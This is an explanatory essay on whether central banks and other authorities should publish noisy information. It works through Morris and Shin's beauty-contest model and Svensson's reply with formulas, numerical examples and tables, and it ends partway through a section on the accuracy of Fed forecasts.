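# Should policy makers publish what they know? The debate over the social value of public information

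## The question and the ideas it rests on

Economists who study the social value of public information look at what happens to a whole group when an authority tells everyone in it the same thing at once. The authority is usually a central bank, sometimes a statistical office or a regulator, and the information is usually an estimate with some error in it. Most people intuitively favour publishing, but economists have disagreed about how far to trust that intuition since 2002, when Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* described conditions under which a more accurate announcement makes people worse off on average.

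The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, faces the choice in a fairly pure form. Before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, the Fed's staff economists prepare a detailed forecast of growth, inflation, unemployment and much else. Committee members get it about a week ahead. Everyone else waits roughly five years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*. (The Fed once put some of these forecasts on its website by accident, in a bundle of files about one of its economic models, as Central Banking reported in *Fed mistakenly releases confidential staff forecasts*.)

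Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, proposed in *Improving Fed communications* (2025) that the Fed release a staff-led forecast once a quarter, alongside the interest-rate decision, with its assumptions and some alternative scenarios. Almost every other major central bank already publishes such a forecast. The Fed has since cut back what it says. Kevin Warsh, who took over as chair in May 2026, shortened the statement that follows each meeting and dropped its guidance about future rates, as Rugaber (2026) described in *Warsh's gamble*. The Fed may also drop the "dot plot", a chart of where each Fed official expects interest rates to go. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thought the chart was probably more trouble than it is worth, given the Fed's poor forecasting record.

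A poor record is not obviously a reason for silence, though, since a weather forecast that is right seven days in ten is still worth hearing. Any case against publishing an honest but inexact estimate needs a reason beyond its inexactness, and the easiest way to find that reason is to start with a person for whom no such case exists.

### One person deciding alone

Suppose a shopkeeper must decide whether to open a second shop. The new shop would earn 10 if demand is strong and lose 12 if demand is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, so the expected result is a loss of 1. The shopkeeper therefore does not open it and earns nothing extra.

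The shopkeeper now gets a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. After a forecast of strong demand, opening the shop has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6. The forecast is for strong demand half the time, so access to it is worth 2.8. If the forecast were right only 52 per cent of the time, opening the shop would lose money on average even after a forecast of strong demand. The shopkeeper would then ignore the forecast, so its value would be zero and could not be lower.

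The general argument has the same shape. Write u(a, θ) for the payoff from action a when the state of the world is θ, and s for the signal. Then

E[ max over a of E(u(a, θ) | s) ] ≥ max over a of E[u(a, θ)].

The left side is the expected payoff of someone who sees s before choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff of someone who chooses without seeing s. The informed person can always make the same choice as the uninformed person, so the left side cannot be smaller.

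The statistician David Blackwell studied how to rank sources of information. The definition used in *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) is that one experiment is more informative than another if a person can achieve every pattern of risk with the first that they can achieve with the second. Equivalently, someone with the better experiment could mimic the worse one by adding noise to the better one's results. A person with the better source does at least as well in every decision problem.

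This result holds only if the information is free, the person maximises expected utility, and the person knows how reliable the source is. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, studied what happens when people don't know the source's reliability. They found that information can then have negative value for some people, depending on their attitude to unknown odds. They also cite an experiment in which most of the participants who disliked unknown odds behaved as if information had negative value for them.

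This matters for central banks because real audiences may well misjudge reliability. Bernanke complains that the media, the public and sometimes policymakers themselves treat the central forecast as a quasi-official view and give too little thought to how far off it might be. His worry is sensible, but it is about people making mistakes. In the argument that Morris and Shin began, a public announcement can do harm even when people reason perfectly and know exactly how noisy the announcement is.

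### Why company changes the answer

The single-person argument breaks down when other people also react to the news. Suppose two farmers draw water from one channel, and each can keep to an agreed share or overdraw. An inspector comes in half of all weeks, at random, and fines anyone who has overdrawn. One farmer's payoffs are as follows.

| What the farmer does | Neighbour keeps to the share | Neighbour overdraws |
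|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the share | 3 | 0.5 |
| Overdraws, no inspection | 5 | 1 |
| Overdraws, inspection | 0 | −1 |
| Overdraws, not knowing which (average) | 2.5 | 0 |

When neither farmer knows what is in the inspector's diary, each expects to earn more by keeping to the share, whatever the neighbour does, so both keep to it and earn 3 each. If the diary is published, nothing changes in the weeks with an inspection. In the other weeks, each farmer earns more by overdrawing, whatever the neighbour does, so both overdraw and earn 1 each. Their average earnings fall from 3 to 2. Either farmer can still ignore the diary, but one who does so alone earns only 0.5 when the neighbour overdraws.

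*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of games in which information helps both players, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who does not, or harms both. *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1999) identifies a class of games in which better information does help, roughly those where it leads to a single outcome that is best for everybody. *A knowledge curse* (Basu and Weibull, 2024) shows that a better understanding of current conditions can undermine cooperation among self-interested people, much as it does for the farmers. Information can also do harm in other ways. For example, Jack Hirshleifer observed in 1971 that early news can destroy the chance to insure.

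The farmers, however, have a motive to take advantage of each other. The debate over central banks centres on a milder and probably more common situation, in which people want both to judge the economy correctly and to act as everyone else does.

### Signals and how to weigh them

The fundamental, θ, is the unknown state of the world that actions should fit, such as the strength of demand next year. Nobody sees θ directly, but each person sees two noisy signals of it. Everyone sees the public signal, y, and knows that everyone else does too. Each person also has a private signal, x, such as a firm's order book or what a trader hears from clients. Each signal equals θ plus an error that averages zero. In the standard set-up, the errors are independent of one another and normally distributed.

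Precision measures how good a signal is. It is one divided by the variance of the signal's error, so a higher number means a more accurate signal. The precision of the public signal is α and that of each private signal is β. Someone who starts with no view about θ and sees both signals should estimate it as

(αy + βx) / (α + β),

which is an average of the two readings with each weighted by its precision.

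Suppose the central bank forecasts demand growth of 3 per cent with a standard error of half a percentage point. The variance is 0.25, so α = 4. A firm's own orders suggest growth of 1 per cent with a standard error of one point, so β = 1. The firm's best estimate is (4 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 2.6 per cent. The precisions add up to 5, so the standard error of the combined estimate is about 0.45, lower than for either signal alone. If the firm cared only about θ, any increase in α would be welcome.

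Firms usually care about what others do as well as about the fundamental, θ. Actions are strategic complements when each person wants to do more if others do more. For example, a café owner can charge more when rival cafés charge more, and an investor's shares will be worth whatever other investors are willing to pay. Actions are strategic substitutes when each person wants to do less if others do more, as when oil producers cut output because they expect rivals to produce more. The coordination weight, r, measures how strongly a person's best action depends on the average action of others relative to the fundamental. It is zero for someone who cares only about θ, positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

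### The beauty contest

Economists usually explain the influence of other people's opinions with an example from John Maynard Keynes. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win can't rely on personal taste, or on a guess about which faces most people find prettiest, because the other readers are also trying to predict the average choice. Each has to work out "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and Keynes suspected that some players carried this reasoning to the fourth and fifth degrees and beyond.

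Keynes thought this was sensible. It makes no sense, he wrote, to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also think the market will price it at 20 in three months. He complained that markets reward skill at predicting prices more than the patient work of valuing a business.

In the newspaper contest, players gain nothing by being right about beauty. Economists now use the term "beauty contest" for a game in which players gain both by matching the fundamental and by matching each other. To play it well, they need higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe, about what others believe that others believe, and so on.

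The firm in the earlier example estimates demand growth at 2.6 per cent, and its best guess is that other firms' order books also indicate 2.6 per cent on average. But it knows that those firms have all seen the central bank's figure of 3 per cent and will give it four times the weight of their own orders, so it expects their average estimate to be (4 × 3 + 2.6) / 5 = 2.92. By the same reasoning, it thinks the other firms expect the average estimate to be 2.984. Each further step brings the result closer to 3, and the firm's own order book, which indicated growth of 1 per cent, soon has almost no effect.

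The published number is a better guide to what other people think than to what is true. A firm that wants to match other firms therefore has good reason to give it more weight than its accuracy warrants. Morris and Shin show that this extra weight can do the group more harm than the information does good, even though nobody in the chain has made an error. The result depends on the published number being noisy. If the central bank could announce θ exactly, everyone would act on it and, in Morris and Shin's model, nobody could improve on the outcome.

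The chain also depends on how people learn the number. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the central bank privately mailed its forecast to every firm without telling anyone it had done so, each firm would learn just as much about demand, but none would know that the others had the same figure. The figure would then be a much weaker guide to what the others would do. Advertisers seem to understand the difference. Morris and Shin cite work by Michael Chwe, who found that advertising costs more per viewer when the audience is large, and that sellers of products people like to consume together are more likely to pay the premium.

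### Where policy stood around 2000

Official opinion was moving firmly towards disclosure when Morris and Shin presented the first version of their argument at a conference on monetary transparency in Frankfurt in October 2000. Before 1994 the Fed did not announce its interest-rate changes. Central bankers spoke of cultivating a "mystique", Bernanke recalls, and reporters had to infer the decisions from movements in the money markets. The first announcement came on 4 February 1994, with the first rate rise in five years. It surprised investors, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4 per cent that day, according to Rugaber. A year later the Fed undertook to announce every change immediately, and from January 2000 it issued a statement after every scheduled meeting, whether or not it had changed anything.

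The shift also had a theoretical basis. A central bank controls only very short-term interest rates. Households and firms respond mostly to long-term rates, share prices and the exchange rate, which depend on what markets expect the central bank to do later. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the Fed, argued in 1998, and again with co-authors in 2001, that policy therefore works best when the central bank is open. On this view, announcements are useful because they align everyone's expectations. Morris and Shin replied that announcements do damage when they align expectations around a mistake.

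Bank regulators were also turning to disclosure. When the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, was revising its 1988 rules on how much capital banks must hold, it made disclosure the third of the new framework's three "pillars". The idea was that investors who could see a bank's risks would punish recklessness themselves. After the financial crises of the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund and others called for more openness from governments too.

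Statisticians' experience was more mixed, since they knew how rough first estimates can be. Japan was debating whether to publish preliminary figures for national output. Australia had moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that noise in the monthly numbers was jolting financial markets. In Britain, critics blamed faulty earnings data for needlessly tight credit in the spring and summer of 1998. Morris and Shin offered these cases as illustrations, and none of them shows that people gave the figures more weight than they deserved, rather than giving a bad figure the weight a normal one would deserve.

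### What the question leaves out

The question here is whether releasing accurate but noisy information helps people make better private decisions, given that they react to each other. Arguments about central bank openness tend to mix this narrow question with others.

Accountability is a separate reason to publish. Donald Kohn, another former vice chair of the Fed, told American Banker in *Talk less, smile more* (2026) that markets, the public and the legislature need to understand why the Fed acts as it does, and that complete opacity is "not conducive to accountability". He could be right even if publishing a particular forecast made firms' pricing decisions a little worse. An elected legislature might reasonably accept that harm so that it can check the work of unelected officials.

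An official may shade a forecast to calm markets or to make a past decision look better, and a sceptical public may discount it. The models in this debate mostly leave this problem out. In them, the authority reports the signal it has, and everyone knows how precise it is. The subject of the announcement matters more. As Morris and Shin point out, central bankers have very good information about their own intentions, but it is far from clear that they can judge the right level of share prices better than anyone else. An argument for keeping quiet about share prices does not automatically apply to interest-rate plans.

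There are three main positions on the narrow question. Morris and Shin argue for restraint, at least where official information is poor and private information is good. Their critics favour disclosure. Some argue that official information is in practice good enough to justify its side effects, others that agreement among firms has a value that Morris and Shin's model leaves out. George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan hold that either side can be right, depending on whether people want to act alike more than is good for them as a group.

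## The case for restraint when everyone watches the same signal

In Morris and Shin's model, a very large number of people each pick a number, a. It might be the growth in demand that a firm plans for, or the price that a trader is willing to pay. Everyone wants a number close to the fundamental, θ, and also close to the numbers that other people pick. Morris and Shin give each person the payoff

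u = −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(L − L̄).

The first term penalizes the squared distance between this person's number and θ. In the second term, L is the average squared distance between this person's number and everybody else's, and L̄ is the average of L over the whole population. The coordination weight, r, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the second term counts.

Subtracting L̄ turns the second term into a contest. A person does well in it by being closer to the crowd than the typical person is, which is possible only if somebody else is further away. Over the whole population L − L̄ averages zero, because the winners' gains equal the losers' losses. Only the first term survives in the average payoff, and Morris and Shin divide it by 1 − r to get their measure of welfare:

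W = −(average of (a − θ)² over everyone).

The case for restraint depends heavily on this model's assumption that agreement has no value to society, however much each person wants it. The assumption seems about right for traders who try to guess each other's next move, since one trader's profit from a good guess is another's loss. It is much less obviously right for firms that set prices, and critics later built models in which agreement among firms does have value to society.

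Bassetto (2022), in *Beauty Contests and Transparency*, a set of lecture slides, writes the second term in a way that makes the incentives easier to see. If ā is the average action, the term equals

−r(a − ā)² + r × (variance of actions across people).

One person in a large population can't change the variance, so only the distance from ā affects anyone's choice. But the variance still enters the payoff. Everyone gains a little when other people's choices are more spread out, because those people are then easier to beat.

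To find the best action, differentiate the expected payoff with respect to a and set the result to zero. This gives

a = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā),

where E stands for the person's expectation given both signals. Someone with r = 3/4 puts a weight of 1/4 on the best guess about θ and 3/4 on the best guess about what others will do.

An older model, in which nobody has a taste for conformity, produces the same rule. In the "island economy" of Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas, each island has its own market for a single good. Sellers supply more when the local price looks high relative to the average price elsewhere, which they have to guess. Buyers' demand depends on the money supply, θ, which they also have to guess. If supply responds with strength b and demand with strength c, the price that clears an island's market follows the best-response rule with r = b/(b + c). A high r could therefore just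 mean that supply is responsive. Morris and Shin admit that the parallel applies only to behaviour, since the island economy has no clear counterpart to their measure of welfare.

If people had only the public signal, they would all set a = y and match each other perfectly. Welfare would be −1/α, so a more precise announcement would always raise it. Greater precision can lower welfare only when people also have private information that the announcement can lead them to give less weight.

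### How people weigh the two signals

Suppose everyone else follows the rule κx + (1 − κ)y, where κ is a weight still to be found. Private errors cancel out in a large population, so the average action is κθ + (1 − κ)y. A person who sees x and y estimates θ as (αy + βx)/(α + β). Putting both of these into the best response gives

a = (1 − r + rκ) × (αy + βx)/(α + β) + r(1 − κ)y.

The private signal x has a weight of β(1 − r + rκ)/(α + β) in this expression. In equilibrium this person follows the same rule as everyone else, so that weight must equal κ. Solving for κ gives β(1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)], and the equilibrium action is

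a = [αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)].

This differs from the best estimate of θ only in that β(1 − r) replaces β. With r = 3/4, a firm acts as if its order book were a quarter as precise as it really is, even though it knows the true precision and uses it to estimate demand.

Morris and Shin also split the action into two parts:

a = (αy + βx)/(α + β) + (y − x) × rαβ / {(α + β)[α + β(1 − r)]}.

The first part is the person's best estimate of θ. The second part pulls the action towards the public signal and away from the private one. Economists in the debate call this pull overreaction, meaning that people give the public signal more weight than would be best for them as a group. The term does not imply panic or wishful thinking, since everyone draws the right conclusions from the evidence and responds as well as possible to everyone else.

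### Guesses about guesses

Matching coefficients finds one equilibrium but leaves open whether there are others. To rule them out, Morris and Shin follow the reasoning of Keynes's beauty contest all the way down. The average action, ā, is the average of choices that other people make by the same rule, so it is possible to substitute the rule into itself over and over:

a = (1 − r) × [E(θ) + rE(Ē(θ)) + r²E(Ē²(θ)) + …].

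Here Ē(θ) is the average estimate of θ in the population, Ē²(θ) is the average estimate of that average, and so on.

Let m = β/(α + β), the weight a person would put on the private signal if only accuracy mattered. A person's own estimate of θ puts weight m on x and the rest on y. When the same person estimates the average estimate, x gets a weight of only m², because the person's guess about other people's private signals puts weight m on x, and those people in turn put weight m on their signals. At the next step the weight is m³. Since m is less than one, the weight on x approaches zero as the steps continue, and the weight on y approaches one. Adding up the whole series gives the equilibrium action above, so the equilibrium is unique.

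The table shows the first few steps for β = 1, α = 1/8 and r = 3/4.

| What the person estimates | Weight on the public signal | Share of this estimate in the final action |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 11% | 25% |
| The average estimate of θ | 21% | 19% |
| The average estimate of that average | 30% | 14% |
| One step further | 38% | 11% |
| All steps together | 33% | 100% |

Nobody needs to do this sum consciously. A firm that has learned from experience how closely other firms follow the central bank would reach the same answer.

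The drift occurs because the law of iterated expectations holds for individuals but not for average opinion. The law is the principle that a person's forecast of their own future forecast equals their forecast today. (Anyone who expects to revise upwards tomorrow should revise upwards now.) Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, show that it fails for average opinion because each round of averaging leans further towards the public signal. If the law held for averages, every term in the series would reduce to E(θ), and people would act on their best estimate of θ. That choice also maximises welfare, so there would be no case for restraint.

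Allen and colleagues cite a general result by Dov Samet showing that, as long as people start from the same prior beliefs, the chain as a whole converges on what someone would expect from public information alone. The drift therefore doesn't depend on bell curves, though they note that with some other distributions a single step can move away from that expectation.

Their paper also supplies a reason for second-guessing that I find more convincing than a bare preference for matching others would be.

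In one model, traders buy an asset when young and sell it when old, so they care about tomorrow's price, not the asset's final payout. In the simplest version, today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's price. If public and private information are equally good, the price three dates before the payout puts a weight of 7/8 on the public signal and 1/8 on the asset's true value. In the full version, traders also learn from past prices, but prices still differ from traders' average estimate of the asset's value and adjust slowly when the true value changes.

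### When a more accurate announcement does harm

Write the signals as y = θ + η and x = θ + ε, where η is the public error and ε the private one. The equilibrium action then misses θ by

a − θ = [αη + β(1 − r)ε] / [α + β(1 − r)].

The two errors are independent, with variances 1/α and 1/β. Squaring the miss and taking the average gives expected welfare:

W = −[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

The α in the numerator reflects volatility, the movement in the average action caused by the public error, which everyone shares. The β(1 − r)² term reflects dispersion, the spread of individual actions around that average caused by private errors.

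Better private information always raises welfare. The derivative of W with respect to β is

(1 − r)[(1 + r)α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + β(1 − r)]³,

which is positive for every r between 0 and 1. The private signal is the one that people underuse, so an improvement in it both reduces their errors and draws them back towards it. (Bassetto extends the formula to strategic substitutes and finds that private precision can do harm there, once r is below −1.)

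For public information the derivative is

[α − β(2r − 1)(1 − r)] / [α + β(1 − r)]³,

which is negative when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right side is positive only if r is above one half. So making the announcement more precise does harm only if people care more about matching each other than about matching θ and the announcement is much less precise than what each person already knows.

The role of one half is easier to see if we treat the weight on the public signal as a free choice. If everyone gives it weight w, the average squared miss is w²/α + (1 − w)²/β. This is a parabola in w, with its lowest point at α/(α + β), the weight that the signal's accuracy justifies. Because a parabola is symmetrical, doubling that weight gives the same result as a weight of zero, which is equivalent to silence. Publishing is therefore better than silence if people give the signal less than double the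 weight it deserves, and worse if they give it more. In equilibrium they give it more than double when α is below β(2r − 1), a level that Morris and Shin called the "hurdle rate" in a 2006 paper with Hui Tong.

### An example with a poor forecast

Let β = 1, r = 3/4 and α = 1/8. If the units are percentage points of demand growth, each firm's own information has a standard error of 1 point, and the central bank's forecast has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Firms that cared only about accuracy would give the forecast a weight of 1/9, but in equilibrium they give it 1/3.

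Suppose demand will grow by 2 per cent but the central bank forecasts 5 per cent, an ordinary error for a forecast this poor. Without the forecast, firms would plan for growth of 2 per cent on average. If they weighed the forecast by its accuracy, they would plan for 2.33 per cent. In equilibrium they plan for 3 per cent and overshoot together.

Over many such forecasts, the average losses are as follows.

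| | Weight on the forecast | Loss from volatility | Loss from dispersion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Disclosure, equilibrium weights | 1/3 | 0.89 | 0.44 | −1.33 |
| Disclosure, weights by accuracy | 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.79 | −0.89 |

The forecast contains useful information, since welfare would rise from −1 to −0.89 if firms gave it the right weight. In equilibrium, it still cuts dispersion by more than half because firms' own errors affect their decisions less. But the central bank's error affects those decisions so much more that welfare falls to −1.33.

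A firm would do worse if it alone switched to the accurate weights. A firm's average payoff is W multiplied by 1 − r, so with r = 3/4 each firm gets −0.33 in equilibrium. A firm that switched alone would get −0.78. It would be closer to θ on average, but it would lose far more by differing from the other firms. If every firm switched, each would get −0.22, which all of them would prefer to the equilibrium.

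The example also uses numbers that favor restraint. With r = 3/4, the expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) equals 1/8, so this forecast has exactly the precision at which disclosure does the most damage. A more precise forecast would do less harm, and so would a less precise one, because firms would largely ignore it. At α = 1/2 disclosure and silence are equally good, and above that disclosure is better. Lars Svensson argued in *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con* (2006) that central banks are very unlikely to be in the harmful range.

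### Changing the set-up

Morris and Shin tried several other versions of the model, some of them in the *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (2002). The simplest has two players, θ is either 0 or 1 with equal odds, and each signal is either right or wrong. A more accurate public signal can still do harm, but only if r is above one half and the players' private signals are right at least 97 per cent of the time.

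The harm is also small in that version. Suppose r = 3/4 and private signals are right 98 per cent of the time. Making the public signal more accurate then lowers welfare until it is right about 78 per cent of the time. At that worst point, the average squared miss is less than 2 per cent larger than with no public signal, whereas in the example with the poor forecast it was a third larger. So only the direction of the result carries over to this quite different kind of signal.

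The model also assumes, for convenience, that private errors are independent. Real firms and traders read the same newspapers and buy the same research, so their private errors are probably correlated. The web appendix covers this case for two players. If the correlation is ρ, each player multiplies β by (1 − r)/(1 − rρ) instead of by 1 − r. With r = 3/4 and ρ = 1/2, the factor is 0.4 instead of 0.25, so players give their private information more weight. A private signal that resembles other people's signals helps predict what they will do, which makes it more useful for coordination. Morris and Shin later pointed out that the assumption of independent errors would also fail if a strong but mistaken conventional wisdom had taken hold.

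The case for restraint can be even stronger if officials care only about the average action, perhaps because they want total investment to suit the state of the economy. Averaging cancels out private errors but not the public error, so officials would want people to give the announcement very little weight. This implies that a large enough population with no public signal would on average get θ exactly right, which is hard to believe of any real economy. Morris and Shin call the example "rather simplistic" because it relies on fully independent errors.

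If actions are strategic substitutes, people exaggerate their differences to avoid doing what everyone else does, and they give their private signals too much weight compared with a world in which everyone has the same information. But this may be the right thing to do. Morris and Shin cite a 1962 model by Roy Radner in which two members of a team lose most when they make the same mistake, so the team does best when each relies on private information more than they would when working alone. The case for restraint therefore applies to activities in which people want to act alike.

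### The advice to officials

If r is above one half, welfare first falls and then rises as the announcement becomes more precise. Officials should therefore either publish nothing or publish the most precise information they can, a corner solution that Morris and Shin describe as "bang-bang". With β = 1 and r = 3/4, a central bank should publish nothing if the highest precision it can reach is 0.4, but should publish at full precision if it can reach 0.6. If precision also costs money, Morris and Shin expect that publishing nothing will often be the better choice.

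In this model, a blurred forecast can be worse than either silence or full disclosure, so the argument for restraint is not advice to be vague. A central bank that blurs a good forecast out of caution could move from the high end of the curve towards its lowest point.

Morris and Shin warn that officials who face a well-informed private sector "would be well advised not to make public any more information" unless they are confident that it will be very precise. The precision required rises in proportion to β, so if firms' own information becomes twice as precise, the announcement must also become twice as precise to be worth making. Good private information can therefore drive out public information, because officials who foresee the harm will publish less. Morris and Shin also suspect that people would spend less on gathering private information if they expected to make little use of it.

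Morris and Shin's examples of noisy statistics fit this advice loosely. A statistical office can often choose between publishing a rough figure soon and a better one later. Japan faced that choice with its preliminary output figures, and Australia with its monthly trade figures. Morris and Shin worry that the error in an early figure will have a disproportionate effect, which may outweigh the benefit of having the figure sooner. But everyone in their model acts once, at the same moment, so the model can't be used to estimate the harm from a delay.

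An official who wanted to follow the advice would also need a value for r, and the paper does not estimate one. Morris and Shin suggest r may have been rising. They quote Paul Krugman, who wrote in 2001 that firms were beginning to make investment decisions in the "hair-trigger" style of financial investors. If so, firms would have become more sensitive to each other and to any error in a public announcement. But the quotation is a columnist's impression of one downturn and can't show whether r is above one half.

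Shin now faces such choices as governor of the Bank of Korea. The bank introduced its own dot plot in 2026 and will review it next year at the earliest (Thomson, 2026, *BoK to review use of dot plot it debuted this year*).

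## The case for disclosure when official information is good

In his reply to Morris and Shin, Svensson accepts their payoffs, equilibrium and measure of welfare, and disputes only the lesson that readers had drawn from the model. The Economist had covered the argument in 2004 under the headline "It's not always good to talk". Svensson thought the same model favoured publishing for any central bank likely to exist.

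The argument starts from the condition for harm, α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r). The right side is zero at r = 1/2 and r = 1, and peaks at 1/8 when r = 3/4. So whatever r is, extra precision can do harm only while the announcement is less than an eighth as precise as one person's private signal. For other values of r the harmful range is narrower. At r = 5/8 or r = 7/8, for example, harm requires the variance of the official error to be more than 10⅔ times that of the private error.

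Svensson found it extremely unlikely that public information would be far less precise than private information. The signals in the model are about the whole economy, which central banks put far more resources into studying than any firm does. He considered even equal precision (α = β) a conservative assumption. The bank's advantage should be larger still when it announces its own intentions.

Information an eighth as precise as a firm's has a typical error only about 2.8 times as large. A professional staff should be able to do better than that, but the gap is not absurdly wide.

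### Improving a forecast and starting one

The threshold of 1/8 applies to a central bank that already publishes and could slightly improve its forecast. For a bank deciding whether to publish at all, the hurdle rate, β(2r − 1), applies instead. Since r is less than 1, the hurdle rate is always below β, so in this model an official signal as precise as a private one is always worth publishing.

With β = 1 and r = 3/4, welfare changes with the precision of the announcement as follows.

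| Precision of the announcement (α) | Standard error | Welfare | A little more precision | Compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No announcement | −1 | Harms | Same |
| 1/8 | 2.8 | −1.33 | Makes no difference | Worse |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | −1 | Helps | Same |
| 1 | 1 | −0.68 | Helps | Better |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.22 | Helps | Better |

For α between 1/8 and 1/2, the two questions have different answers. At α = 1/4, where welfare is −1.25, improving the forecast slightly would raise welfare, but withdrawing the forecast would raise it more.

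Later economists have sometimes used the threshold for small improvements in official information to judge whether to publish it at all. Cecchetti and Hakkio (2009), in *Inflation targeting and private sector forecasts*, write that Morris and Shin's conclusion holds only if official noise is at least eight times private noise. That is correct for small improvements, but at r = 3/4, silence is better than publishing whenever official noise is more than twice private noise.

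The two thresholds also behave differently as people care more about matching each other. The next table again sets β = 1.

| Coordination weight (r) | More precision harms if α is below | Publishing beats silence if α is above | Welfare at the worst precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.2 | −1.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5 | −1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.8 | −2.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −25.3 |

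When r is close to 1, people will follow almost any public forecast, however bad, so publishing a very poor one sharply reduces welfare. Improving the forecast then raises welfare, but the forecast must be nearly as accurate as private information before welfare returns to what it would be with no forecast. At r = 0.9, a bank whose typical error is 15 per cent larger than a firm's would do better not to publish.

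### Silence is rarely on offer

Svensson (2003) makes another argument, which doesn't depend on the factor of eight, in *Comment on Jeffrey D. Amato and Hyun Song Shin*. Amato and Shin had applied Morris and Shin's reasoning to a fuller model of the economy. They found that introducing poor public information could make inflation more volatile when private information was good, but that inflation became steadier as the public information improved. Svensson pointed out that government agencies and private forecasters already publish a great deal. The second finding is the relevant one because a central bank can't choose a world with no public information.

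Suppose other publications already give the public a combined precision of 0.05, again with β = 1 and r = 3/4. Welfare is then −1.25 before the central bank publishes anything. Adding a bank forecast with independent errors raises welfare if it brings total public precision above 0.25, half the level required when there is no other public information. If the existing precision is 1/8 or more, any additional forecast with independent errors raises welfare.

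This argument depends on what counts as public. A statistical release that only a few analysts read is hardly common knowledge, and a central bank's forecast might be the first number on the subject that everybody watches. If so, the economy had less public information before the forecast than the volume of published data suggests.

Svensson also observed that r depends partly on monetary policy. In Amato and Shin's example, a firm sets its price by looking at other prices, with weight 1 − ξ, and at total spending in the economy, with weight ξ. Suppose the central bank keeps p + λ × (output gap) on target, where p is the price level, the output gap is the distance of output from its normal level, and λ is the weight the bank gives to output. The coordination weight is then r = 1 − ξ/λ. If ξ = 0.2, r is 0.8 under a bank with λ = 1 and 0.5 under a stricter bank with λ = 0.4. Under the stricter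 bank, a firm that expects others to raise prices also expects a sharper fall in demand, so it has less reason to follow them. A bank worried about overreaction could therefore reduce it by changing policy while continuing to publish.

Other extensions favour restraint. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act directly on its information as well as announce it, and find that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's conclusions.

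### When officials and firms make the same mistake

In a 2006 reply, Morris, Shin and Hui Tong accepted Svensson's calculations. They noted that the hurdle for publishing is high when r is close to 1, and that whether official information clears it is an empirical matter that depends on the context. They also gave an example in which a more precise announcement does harm when r is only 1/2, which could not happen with independent errors.

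The example has two people, and each gets the private signal

x = θ + z/2 + ε/2.

Here ε is a personal error, and z is an error that both people share, such as a mistaken conventional wisdom. The central bank can collect two readings. One is θ + ωz, where ω measures how much of the shared error gets into it. The other is θ + c, where c is an error that only the bank makes. All the errors are independent and have a variance of 1. The bank can either combine its readings into the best possible estimate of θ or publish only the second.

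At ω = 1, people do better with the cruder figure, even though its error variance is 1 and the best estimate's is 1/2. Breaking the average loss down by source shows why.

| What the bank publishes | Weight on the private signal | Loss from the shared error | Loss from personal errors | Loss from the bank's own error | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, ω = 1 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.389 |
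| Cruder independent figure | 4/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.347 |
| Best estimate, ω = 1/2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

At ω = 1, the best estimate and each private signal contain the same amount of the shared error z, so half of z ends up in people's actions however they weigh the two. The cruder figure does not contain z, so people can use it to reduce the influence of the conventional wisdom on their actions.

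Svensson had seen the example before it was published and preferred ω = 1/2, the value that would apply if the bank collected private signals and averaged them. Each person's own signal is then a noisier version of information the bank has already used, so both people ignore their own signals and follow the announcement, and welfare rises to −0.20. The two policies are equally good when ω is about 0.81. Since z enters the private signals with a weight of 1/2, the example counts against the best estimate only if the bank's first reading is at least 1.6 times as exposed to the conventional wisdom as a private signal. That could be true of a bank whose staff talk mostly to market economists, but it is a demanding condition.

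The beauty contest also explains only part of the reversal. If r is set to zero, so that nobody cares about matching anyone, the average loss at ω = 1 is still lower with the cruder figure (0.333) than with the best estimate (0.375), because merging the two readings prevents people from weighing them separately. If the bank published both readings, the loss at r = 1/2 would be 0.36, compared with 0.389 for the best estimate and 0.347 for the cruder figure. Only the gap between 0.36 and 0.347 comes from people's wish to match each other.

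### How good official forecasts have been

Svensson cited Romer and Romer (2000), *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, as evidence that official information is good. The paper compares the Fed staff's confidential forecasts with forecasts that businesses could buy or read at the time. An earlier version, Romer and Romer (1996), *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, covers staff forecasts from 1965 to 1991 and describes the test in detail. The test is whether the gap between the staff forecast and a commercial forecast predicts the commercial forecaster's error. If the staff expected inflation of 5 per cent, a commercial forecaster expected 4 per cent, and inflation on average turned out at 5 per cent, the coefficient on the gap would be 1, and someone who had both forecasts should have ignored the commercial one.

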